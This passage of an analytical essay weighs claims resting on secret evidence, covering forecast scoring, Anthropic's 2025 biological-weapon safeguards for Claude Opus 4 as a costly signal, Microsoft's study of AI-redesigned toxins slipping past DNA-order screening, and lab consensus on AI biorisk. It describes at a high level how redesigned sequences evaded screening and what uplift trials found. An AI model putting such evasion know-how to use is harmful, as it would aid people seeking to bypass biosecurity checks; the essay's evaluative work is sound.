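Secret forecasts can still be scored for accuracy. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal drafts but left the numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged whether the forecast events had happened.

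In 94% of cases the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The analysts scored 0.074, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers, so these analysts were not exaggerating to get attention.

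The study also shows how much of an expert's output goes unscored. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were so vague that no one could clearly say whether they had come true. Another group had no numbers because the analysts had used words such as "could" and "might". Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts, so they would have left out Amodei's written warning. When they included the vague forecasts and gave them middling marks, the Brier score worsened only to 0.090. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) later examined a larger set of forecasts and again found them accurate but underconfident.

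Tetlock and Mellers give several reasons to be cautious about inferring from the Canadian results that people with secret information forecast well. Philip Tetlock's earlier research found that political experts forecast poorly, but many of those forecasts were for five years ahead or more, while 96% of the Canadian ones were for less than a year ahead. Many of the Canadian questions may also have been easy. More than half of the forecasts were almost perfect, and a forecaster in Phoenix can get an excellent score by predicting sunshine. The analysts were also accountable to their managers, which tends to improve judgement.

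The analysts' questions also differed in kind from those about AI and weapons. The analysts mostly predicted public events, such as whether a country would start a war, and soon learned whether they were right. The American analysts who believed in Iraq's mobile germ factories were judging a hidden fact about the present and got no such feedback. Even if they had predicted every election and war correctly, that would be little evidence of how well they assessed an informant like Curveball.

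The little direct evidence on whether forecasting skill transfers from one kind of question to another is not encouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the long-term risks to humanity. In the later survey, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a lower median risk of a large outbreak, 0.18% against 0.3%, but the group was small and its estimates varied widely. If someone has predicted AI benchmarks well, an outsider can reasonably give some extra weight to their forecast of another benchmark. Their forecast about terrorists should get only a little extra weight, because it depends on terrorists' intentions and skills, which benchmarks don't measure.

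### How a claimant could build a record

Few of those making claims in either field have a track record. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. AI companies could begin with dated predictions about harmless tests. For example, a company might give a 40% chance that, by the end of next year, novices using its best model without safeguards will complete a set of ordinary laboratory tasks at twice the rate of novices with only the internet. It would have to name the tasks, the comparison group and the judges. Such a forecast would not help an attacker, and everyone could see whether it came true. The company should also publish the predictions it expects to fail, because otherwise outsiders will see only its warnings.

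Some predictions are too dangerous to publish even in outline, but a claimant can still commit to them in advance. The usual method is to write the prediction in a file and run it through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The claimant publishes the string immediately and the file later. Changing even a comma would produce a different string, so anyone can check that the claimant has not rewritten the prediction. With a sound hash function, nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Someone could still guess a short prediction and test the guess, so the claimant should add some random characters to the file.

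In July 2023 Anthropic could have made a sealed list of the steps in making a biological weapon that its models could not yet fill in, with the probability that they would be able to fill in each one by July 2026. If the list was still too dangerous to publish by then, a government AI security institute could have opened it, tested the new models and announced only a score for the accuracy of the forecasts. This is close to what happened with the Canadian forecasts, most of which remain secret although their accuracy is public.

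Sealing a prediction proves only that it existed on a certain date. A dishonest claimant could seal ten contradictory predictions and open the one that came true, so the claimant has to say at the start how many there are and commit to opening all of them. One success would also be weak evidence of skill. On questions where a guesser has an even chance, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time is only 1.6 times as likely as the guesser to get a single one right, but about seven times as likely to get exactly eight out of ten right.

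## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards as a costly signal

A company spends almost nothing to make a forecast, even one that it seals and opens on time. Anthropic took a more expensive step on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, under stricter protections than it had used before, mainly because it feared that the model might help people make biological weapons. Outsiders could see that the company was paying for the protections, though they could not see all the evidence behind its fear. How much they should infer depends on what the protections cost and what Anthropic got in return.

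### A danger Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules that match a model's protections to its abilities. It requires stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. It also requires them when the company hasn't shown that a model falls far enough short of that point. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 could give this much help, but applied the protections because it could not rule that out.

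In the most informative published test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
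| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significantly to it. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to be reassuring. That was reasonable given how small the groups were. If the ± figures are margins of error, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.3 to more than 6. However, every participant made critical mistakes, and Anthropic described written plans as a much weaker test than a real attempt.

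The other published results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology exercise, just above the 0.8 that Anthropic took as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on another, in the range that called for more testing. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the company's threshold of 27 and one fewer than an older model. Deloitte's biosecurity staff probed Opus 4 for three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but the model also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

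Anthropic's post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) also reports a small laboratory pilot from 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and the company saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people think. A trial with eight people and easy tasks is weak evidence about both Claude's effect and the importance of hands-on skill.

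Anthropic withheld some of its test results and thresholds, the rubric for grading the plans, and its account of which attacks worried it most. It said describing those attacks might encourage people to attempt them. It did give its complete assessment to the outside partners who tested the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which is also redacted, opens with a note that the missing material includes proprietary information and unfinished analyses as well as information that could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the secrecy protected the public rather than the company.

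### What the protections cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the extra computing they needed as moderate. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that for some models they made up close to 5% of the cost of answering users, which reduced the company's profit margins. The classifiers also blocked some harmless requests, although Anthropic could exempt customers it had vetted.

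The rest of the cost was security, because a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without any classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, including a requirement that a second person approve an employee's access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had anticipated in its policy.

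Anthropic also limited the burden of its safeguards. It released the less capable Sonnet 4 on the same day without the stricter protections, and it said it might remove them from Opus 4 if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had amended its policy so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. But a company that can relax a standard shortly before having to meet it has more control over how burdensome its signal is than outsiders might assume.

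### Cheap talk

Without the protections, Anthropic's statement would have been close to what economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* uses the term for communication in which listeners can't verify what a speaker says and the speaker can lie at no direct cost. In the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a well-informed sender chooses a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender can credibly report only a rough range, and the messages become more informative as their interests converge.

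Suppose a danger's level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a company wants the public to respond as if the level were 0.1 higher than it really is. If the public believed exact figures, the company would inflate each one, so the public would soon stop believing them. The public can still believe two vague messages, "low" for levels below 0.3 and "high" for levels above it. It then responds to the average level in each range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".

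A company that knows the level is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two available responses, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. It prefers to say "low" at any lower level and "high" at any higher one. Both messages are therefore honest, but "high" covers everything from a moderate danger to an extreme one. If the company wanted a response 0.25 or more above the truth, the public would learn nothing from either message.

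"We cannot rule it out" is a vague message of this kind, which an honest company could send at very different levels of danger. Anthropic took some risk in making the statement, because the outside partners who had its full assessment could have objected to a false account. But they would have struggled to show that Anthropic *could* rule the danger out.

### When an action separates believers from pretenders

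Actions can convey more than words if they cost more for someone who is bluffing. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses education as its main example. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 in money and effort, and anyone else 1. The employer pays 2 to people with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

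Able workers will get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1, but the others will not because it would cost them 1.5. The employer can then tell who is able by who has the education, even if it teaches nothing useful. If it cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a company that issues a warning and adopts safeguards. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to the company, whether or not it believes its own warning, and that the safeguards have a net cost of 6 for a believer and 14 for a pretender. The believer would gain 4 by adopting them and the pretender would lose 4, so only the believer would adopt them. Outsiders could then infer belief from the safeguards, because the value of being believed lies between the two net costs. A high net cost alone would not make this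 possible. If it were 14 for both companies, neither would adopt the safeguards, and if it were 6 for both, both would.

The net costs can differ even if both companies pay the same bills. Say the safeguards cost 16 and bring in 2 through side benefits, such as better protection of trade secrets. The pretender's net cost is then 14. The believer also expects the safeguards to make its product less likely to contribute to a disaster. If it values that at 8, its net cost is 6. Spence similarly allows for benefits of education other than higher pay.

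### Whether a pretender would have paid

The safeguards' net burden on Anthropic probably depended on what it believed. If it thought Opus 4 might help someone make a weapon, it could expect the classifiers that blocked dangerous answers to protect the public and spare the company a share of the blame. Otherwise, it could expect them only to use up computing power and annoy biologists.

That gap may not have been wide enough to deter a pretender, because a reputation for caution is valuable to any AI company. It can attract business customers who fear scandal and researchers who care about safety, and give the company more influence over legislation. If these gains raised the value of being believed from 10 to 15, a pretender would pay the 14 too. In his essay, Amodei supports laws that require AI companies to be open about their safety practices, and suggests that it may soon be time for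 a law aimed specifically at biological weapons. If such a law required classifiers, complying would cost less for a company that already ran them than for a rival that had to start.

Anthropic's security spending is weak evidence of what it believed about biological weapons. Its model weights are among the most valuable things it owns, so it had good reason to protect them from thieves anyway, and it said that many of the new controls were established practice at other security-conscious organisations. The classifiers are better evidence, because their only commercial benefit is to the company's reputation. But a company that was only pretending to be worried could plausibly afford to spend 5% of its running costs on them, especially as they blocked only a narrow range of requests.

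It also matters whether the company keeps paying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes sunk costs, which a sender accepts from the start, from instalment costs, which it pays later. Classifiers are an instalment cost because a company pays to run them every time its model answers a question, and it could save money at any time by quietly weakening them. Amodei worries that rivals will do this. Anthropic went on paying, and by January 2026 it had applied the Level 3 protections to three later models.

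CSET also describes a signal called tying hands, in which a sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic did this when it published its policy, so activating the safeguards partly shows that it kept a promise. However, Anthropic also decided whether the promise applied. Its trial result of 2.53 was below 2.8, which gave it a respectable excuse to keep the old protections. A company that mainly wanted to save money would probably have used that excuse, so Anthropic's decision not to is some evidence that it cared about more than costs. But a company that wanted to appear worried would have made the same decision.

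Outsiders also need to be able to check that a company has done what it announced. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without taking the action behind it. Users could see for themselves that Opus 4 refused certain biology questions, and Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for weaknesses in the classifiers. The public had only Anthropic's word for most of the 100 security controls. The safeguards are therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and most of that evidence comes from the classifiers.

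### From the company's belief to the danger

Evidence that a company believes its warning is much weaker evidence that the warning is true, as Powell's speech showed.

The difference can be large. Suppose that an outsider gives the danger a 10% chance of being real. A company whose staff already worry about AI might take the danger seriously 90% of the time if it is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Suppose also that a company that takes it seriously adopts safeguards 80% of the time, and that any other company does so 20% of the time, for show. The chance of seeing safeguards is then:

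- if the danger is real: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%
- if it is not real: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

The likelihood ratio for the danger is 74/56, or about 1.3. Seeing the safeguards raises the outsider's belief that the company is sincere from 63% to 87%, but raises belief in the danger only from 10% to about 13%. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the people who are worried would probably have been worried even if the danger weren't real.

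A sincere company may also pay to prevent a danger it thinks unlikely. If a safeguard costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth buying whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. Buying cheap protection against a catastrophe therefore shows only that the company thinks the probability is not negligible. In its September 2025 post, Anthropic placed AI and biological weapons among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and said that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

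The timing weakens the inference further. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under stricter protections even if it had not found them necessary by then. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it wanted to start learning how to improve them. It would therefore probably have activated Level 3 for a wide range of test results. This makes the activation weak evidence about the secret results for Opus 4, and better evidence that the company expected its models to reach the threshold soon.

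To judge the danger itself, outsiders have to look at the tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI companies had published. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. A high score on a biology benchmark is ambiguous, although a low one is reassuring. The tests also provided little evidence against the sceptics' view that the main obstacles are hands-on skill and access to a laboratory.

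Ho and Berg could not interpret Anthropic's planning trial with any confidence. The company had not explained where its thresholds came from, and one of them looked impossible to reach. Anthropic defined significant additional risk as five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which no model could have reached unless scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a rise of 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing the rubric might help an attacker, but saw no such reason for leaving out the range of possible scores.

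Ho and Berg nevertheless thought that Anthropic was largely justified in activating the protections. These two judgements are compatible because the tests were too weak to either establish or exclude the danger, and the precaution imposed a fairly small burden. They also pointed out that AI companies have a motive to test or report too little, since alarming results create extra work before a release. Anthropic had described ten biological tests of Opus 4, and OpenAI four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Four other companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, had apparently published nothing on whether they ran any.

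### Anthropic's later statements

Amodei described the 2025 results more boldly in his 2026 essay than the company had at the time. He wrote that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed that AI models might already be giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". In the published trial, Opus 4 multiplied the average grade of a written plan by about two and a half. A plan with a higher grade can still have almost no chance of working, and all the participants made critical mistakes. The public results did not support the stronger wording, though Anthropic may have had secret results that did. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same period, found no clear benefit for novices on its core tasks.

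Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report mainly about people who had abused its products, states that tests of its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had "clearly" shown them to be well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. A reader who remembered only that Anthropic had switched on special protections for Opus 4 might take this as an admission that the company had raised a false alarm.

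But the two statements are about different people. In 2025 the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would help someone with basic scientific training make a known kind of weapon. The 2026 statement is about people who already have advanced skills, and a model can be nearly useless to them while still helping someone with only basic training. The later report also says that the safeguards on the 2025 models were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons, which matches what Anthropic said when it introduced those safeguards.

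Anthropic had also reached much the same verdict about skilled users in May 2025. Its policy had a higher level, AI Safety Level 4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The company ruled out that level for Opus 4, partly because expert testers thought the model unlikely to give other experts much help in developing new threats. It ruled out even the novice threshold for Sonnet 4. These reassurances improve its record as a source of warnings. Still, "clearly" was a strong word to use in 2026, since in 2025 Anthropic had called its work on the higher level preliminary.

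The 2026 report no longer offers the same reassurance about skilled users. It says the evidence about current models is uncertain and that Anthropic has therefore restricted a wide range of biology questions on its newest ones, most notably Claude Fable 5. Like the 2025 warning, it says only that the company can't rule out a danger. But the new limits are probably a costlier signal than the old classifiers, because they affect far more legitimate research and Anthropic wants scientists as customers. They also address what Kuhn and Palacios considered the more serious danger, people who already know how to work with viruses.

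## Microsoft's toxin study, with data open only to approved readers

Anthropic showed its full assessment of Opus 4 to partners it had picked. A group led by Microsoft was more open, and let any scientist with a good reason to see its secret data apply for access. In *Science* in October 2025, the group reported that AI could redesign toxins so that the software meant to stop people from ordering them often failed to recognise the new versions.

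### Testing the software that screens DNA orders

Cells build proteins from instructions in DNA, and laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies. Many of these companies screen each order with software that mainly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI design tools can change a protein's sequence while keeping nearly the same predicted shape. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, asked whether the software would still detect a toxin altered in this way.

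Microsoft's researchers began with thousands of AI-redesigned versions of one well-known toxin. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they worked with two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), whose filters missed the redesigned sequences. eWeek's headline, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, gives the most dramatic figure, while Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says more cautiously that most of the versions "might evade" screening. Jake Beal tested 10,000 versions on the screening software his team makes at RTX BBN Technologies, and it flagged almost none of them. He recalls in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) that his heart froze at the result.

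The group then ran a larger test to see whether the problem and the fix extended beyond one toxin. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the researchers used three open-source AI models to produce 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins, mostly toxins and a few from viruses. They sent these to four developers of screening software. They also predicted each protein's shape by computer and paid most attention to the versions that stayed closest to the original, since those seemed most likely to work.

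According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the software flagged nearly all the proteins in their natural form, but its performance on the redesigned ones varied widely. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that some tools had flagged barely any of the versions most likely to work. After the developers updated their software, it missed about 3% of those versions.

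### Nobody made the proteins

The 3% is not the chance that an attacker would succeed, because the researchers worked entirely on computers and never learned whether any of the redesigned toxins was toxic. As with Relman's chatbot, the warning involves several claims. The study tested whether the software missed the sequences, but not whether the proteins would work or whether someone could produce and use them.

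Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, who is also an executive at a biotechnology company, pointed out that turning a sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*). Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted laboratory tests as a reality check, but he told NPR that the treaties against biological weapons might forbid them (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025).

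Testing harmless proteins avoids that problem. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, redesigned safe proteins with AI and tested them in the lab. Proteins with the right predicted shape did not necessarily work. The team concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped detection. That makes the original discovery much less frightening. The US standards agency NIST had posted a summary of the study by the summer of 2025, months before the *Science* paper and its headlines.

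Horvitz, Wittmann and James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist, co-wrote both studies. Outsiders should trust them more because they helped publish evidence that weakened their own warning.

Diggans also told reporters that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people attempting misuse might be close to zero. He may well be right, but that count can't include suspicious orders that the screening missed.

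### What readers can and cannot see

The first repair took a week or two, according to Wittmann, but deciding what to publish took at least a year and a half. A biosecurity official from the National Security Council read the early paper on the first toxin and advised the researchers not to distribute it. *Science* then rejected their first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Peer reviewers wanted some of the details the group had held back.

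The group's solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, described three tiers of restricted material: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged, and the computer code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out the terms of access. Applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of non-disclosure. IBBIS tells unsuccessful applicants why and lets them reply. It can also release material once the danger has passed.

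Everyone else can read how the researchers designed the study, how many proteins they used, what the overall results were and who took part. The researchers asked whether publishing each item would make an attacker's work any easier, and they restored a lot of information that they had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024.

A sceptic would probably want the record of which sequences the software flagged, to recalculate the detection rates. No tier of the data would show whether the toxins work, because nobody has that evidence. Much of the doubt about this study therefore has nothing to do with secrecy, and an approved reader would be nearly as uncertain about the real danger as a member of the public.

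Some omissions protect companies as well as the public. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, gave the updated software a harder test. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper calls their makers "Provider 1" to "Provider 4", so outsiders can't tell which companies' tools did worse. Naming the weakest tool might help an attacker choose where to order, and it would also embarrass a company whose staff may have helped write the paper.

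### What the offer of access is worth

A claimant who lets qualified critics inspect the data risks exposure if the data are poor. Suppose a claimant with sound data would offer access 50% of the time, and one with poor data 10% of the time. The offer then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of sound data. If the claimant with poor data had less to fear from critics because of a friendly gatekeeper, and offered access 25% of the time, the ratio would fall to 2.

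AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, which is too generous. Alexanian, of IBBIS, co-wrote the study, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme. Nothing suggests that IBBIS would turn a critic away to protect its co-authors, and a critic refused for weak reasons could show the refusal letter to a journalist. Still, the arrangement would be more convincing if the organization that approves readers had no part in the research.

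The non-disclosure terms matter too. It would be sensible to bar approved readers from sharing the sequences. But if the terms also barred them from saying publicly that the detection rates were wrong, Microsoft would avoid most of the risk of having its errors exposed, and outsiders would lose most of their reason to be impressed that it let those readers see the data. Microsoft's summary of the terms doesn't make clear whether readers can report such errors.

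The offer of access will count for more once outside researchers have used it and reported what they found. The 2026 follow-up used sequences from the original study, but it was hardly an outside check, because the original 12 authors wrote it with one newcomer. Casadevall and Relman both praised the original study's approach when it came out, but neither told NPR that he had examined the restricted data.

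### The companies that changed their products

Developers of screening software saw the secret data and then changed their products. Such a change can be better evidence than praise because, like a costly signal, it involves an expense, though someone other than the claimant bears it. But these companies also collaborated on the study. Employees of Twist and IDT, which sell DNA, co-authored it, as did three people from RTX BBN.

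The developers' collaboration on the study does little to weaken the claim that their old software failed. They ran the sequences through their own products and saw the results directly, and they were admitting a fault in something customers rely on for safety. Few companies would invent such a fault to get a paper in *Science*. Integrated DNA Technologies tells its own customers that AI-designed proteins could evade traditional screening.

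The companies had more to gain from showing that the repair worked than from showing the earlier failures, so an outsider should treat the 3% a little more cautiously. Horvitz and Wittmann built the tests for the updated software, so the developers did not evaluate their own work. But Microsoft also wanted a success, and every developer relied on the same computer predictions of which proteins were likely to function. If those predictions were poor, agreement among the four companies would not reveal it.

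The updates are much weaker evidence that the redesigned toxins are dangerous than that the software missed them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would update its software 90% of the time if it had missed the sequences and 5% of the time otherwise. The update then has a likelihood ratio of 18 for the claim that the software failed. A responsible company would probably make the same update whether or not the toxins worked, since nobody knew and the repair was quick. If it would do so 90% of the time if they worked and 80% if they didn't, the ratio for the claim that they work is only about 1.1. Most reasonable changes to these figures would still leave a large gap between the two ratios.

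Companies outside the project could have provided more independent evidence. In July 2024 the group told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the flaw and the updated software. Diggans says they were grateful, and Microsoft says that companies around the world adopted the updates. Both are collaborators describing other people's reactions, and Diggans chairs the consortium. Installing a ready-made update also costs little. A rival with no part in the study would have provided stronger evidence by inspecting the data and then either paying for an expensive change or publicly deciding not to act.

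Some participants also have a stake in government policy. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) cites the study in support of a US Senate bill that would make screening mandatory. Most screening is still voluntary. A mandate would bring customers to the makers of screening software and force competitors of Twist and IDT to pay for screening, as those two already do. This is a reason to check how the participants describe the size of the danger, but not to suspect them of faking the test.

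### When silence suggests weak evidence

Microsoft's group offered access to its data, but most people who base claims on secret evidence don't. A well-known argument in economics suggests that outsiders should think worse of those who withhold access. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost, but cannot forge the proof. The seller may stay silent, but buyers know that the seller has the information.

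The same argument applies to a claimant who wants the public to think its evidence is strong. Suppose the strength of the evidence is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If everyone stayed silent, the public would assume the average, 3. Claimants with a 4 or 5 would look stronger if they published, so they do. The public then knows that anyone still silent has a 1, 2 or 3, and assumes 2. Claimants with a 3 now have a reason to publish too, and once they do, the public assumes 1.5 for the rest. Claimants with a 2 then publish for the same reason. Only those with a 1 stay silent, and the public correctly takes silence as a sign of the weakest evidence.

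The argument depends on the claimants with the best evidence publishing first, and in biology they may be the ones who can't publish. Relman told NPR about an earlier team whose AI had designed 40,000 molecules, many of them probably lethal. The team kept the chemical structures secret because it thought them far too dangerous to share. If claimants with a 4 or a 5 withhold their evidence for safety, the others can stay silent without revealing that theirs is weaker. When all five kinds are silent, the public assumes a 3. Claimants with a 1 or a 2 would then lose by publishing and those with a 3 would gain nothing, so everyone stays silent and the public learns nothing from the silence.

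Real claimants are less uniform, but the effect is similar. If they withhold strong evidence 80% of the time and weak evidence 60% of the time, withholding has a likelihood ratio of 80/60, or 1.33. Someone who gave the evidence a 10% chance of being strong would raise that only to about 13%. An outsider who doesn't know whether claimants withhold strong or weak evidence more often should keep the original estimate.

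Alfonso Valencia, of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025) that the Microsoft group's decision to withhold software, so that nobody could develop countermeasures, was further evidence that such defences are weak. He has a point, because publication would be less of a risk to a perfect defence. But the withheld code also includes the system that generated the redesigned toxins. The group would have had good reason to keep that private even if the updated screening software were excellent, because some companies don't screen their orders at all. Wittmann and colleagues provide better evidence for his conclusion when they state that the current software would become ineffective if AI could design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

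Restricted access brings back much of the force of the original argument. Showing dangerous data to a few vetted readers is far safer than publishing it, so a claimant with strong evidence loses the best reason for keeping it from everyone. Suppose that such a claimant would refuse even restricted access 30% of the time, and one with weak evidence 75% of the time. The refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.4. In the first example of Bayes' rule, a warning with a ratio of 3 raised belief from 10% to 25%. If the claimant then turns away every vetted reader, the combined ratio is 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, and belief ends at about 12%. The refusal has cancelled nearly all of the warning. (Multiplying in this way treats a true claim as one with strong evidence behind it.)

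Refusals forced by classification or a contract deserve more patience. If Relman refused to share his transcript, outsiders would learn something about the company that holds the contract and almost nothing about him. Small research groups may also lack the money or time to set up a scheme like Microsoft's, which took an endowment and many months of argument. That excuse is getting weaker now that other groups can copy the scheme, and Alexanian says IBBIS is already discussing similar arrangements with some of them. The excuse was always weak for a large AI company, which could easily pay for a secure reading room.

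## Agreement among AI companies and outside testers

Most outsiders will never see the secret evidence, but they can see who agrees with whom. By late 2026, three leading AI companies, a British government institute, two researchers at RAND and most of the experts in a national security survey had given some kind of warning about AI and biological weapons. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached its view separately, because many of them used the same tests, consulted the same people and had the same kind of attacker in mind.

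### Who warned, and on what evidence

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the safeguards for that level to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and to GPT-5 in August. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold and called its decision precautionary. By December, according to Transformer, it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) classifies all three models in a new family as High, including the cheapest.

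Google DeepMind added protections to its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model in 2025 because it considered the model's technical knowledge an early warning sign. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe this decision alongside similar precautions by OpenAI and by Anthropic, whose precaution concerned Claude Opus 4. The three rivals had reached much the same cautious position within a few months. OpenAI and Anthropic had said only that they could not rule out the danger, and Google DeepMind had reported a sign that it might be approaching. Bengio and colleagues called the evidence as a whole "limited and contested".

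The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models had become better than people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. The institute doesn't sell models, so it lacks the companies' commercial motives, but it has some reason to find dangers because its job is to look for them.

The best-known evidence about troubleshooting comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio introduced in spring 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and its designers left out overtly hazardous material. A correct answer must pick out every true statement from a list. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not consult colleagues or AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos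 and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), reports that the virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, compared with 43.8% for the leading model. That model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94% of the virologists.

Later models did better. An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026 and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5. They thought it was probably less useful to novices because it tended to withhold practical details, but that it might still help experienced people plan. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the next flagship model outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Outsiders can read SecureBio's scores and methods, but they have to trust that its questions are good.

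Brent and McKelvey (2025), two researchers at RAND, a research organisation that often advises governments, went further than the companies. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they questioned three models from 2024 about making a virus, judged the instructions accurate, and concluded that these models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. They relied on these conversations and on historical cases, and did not run a trial in which people tried to follow the instructions. Chan and colleagues point out that an earlier RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without AI.

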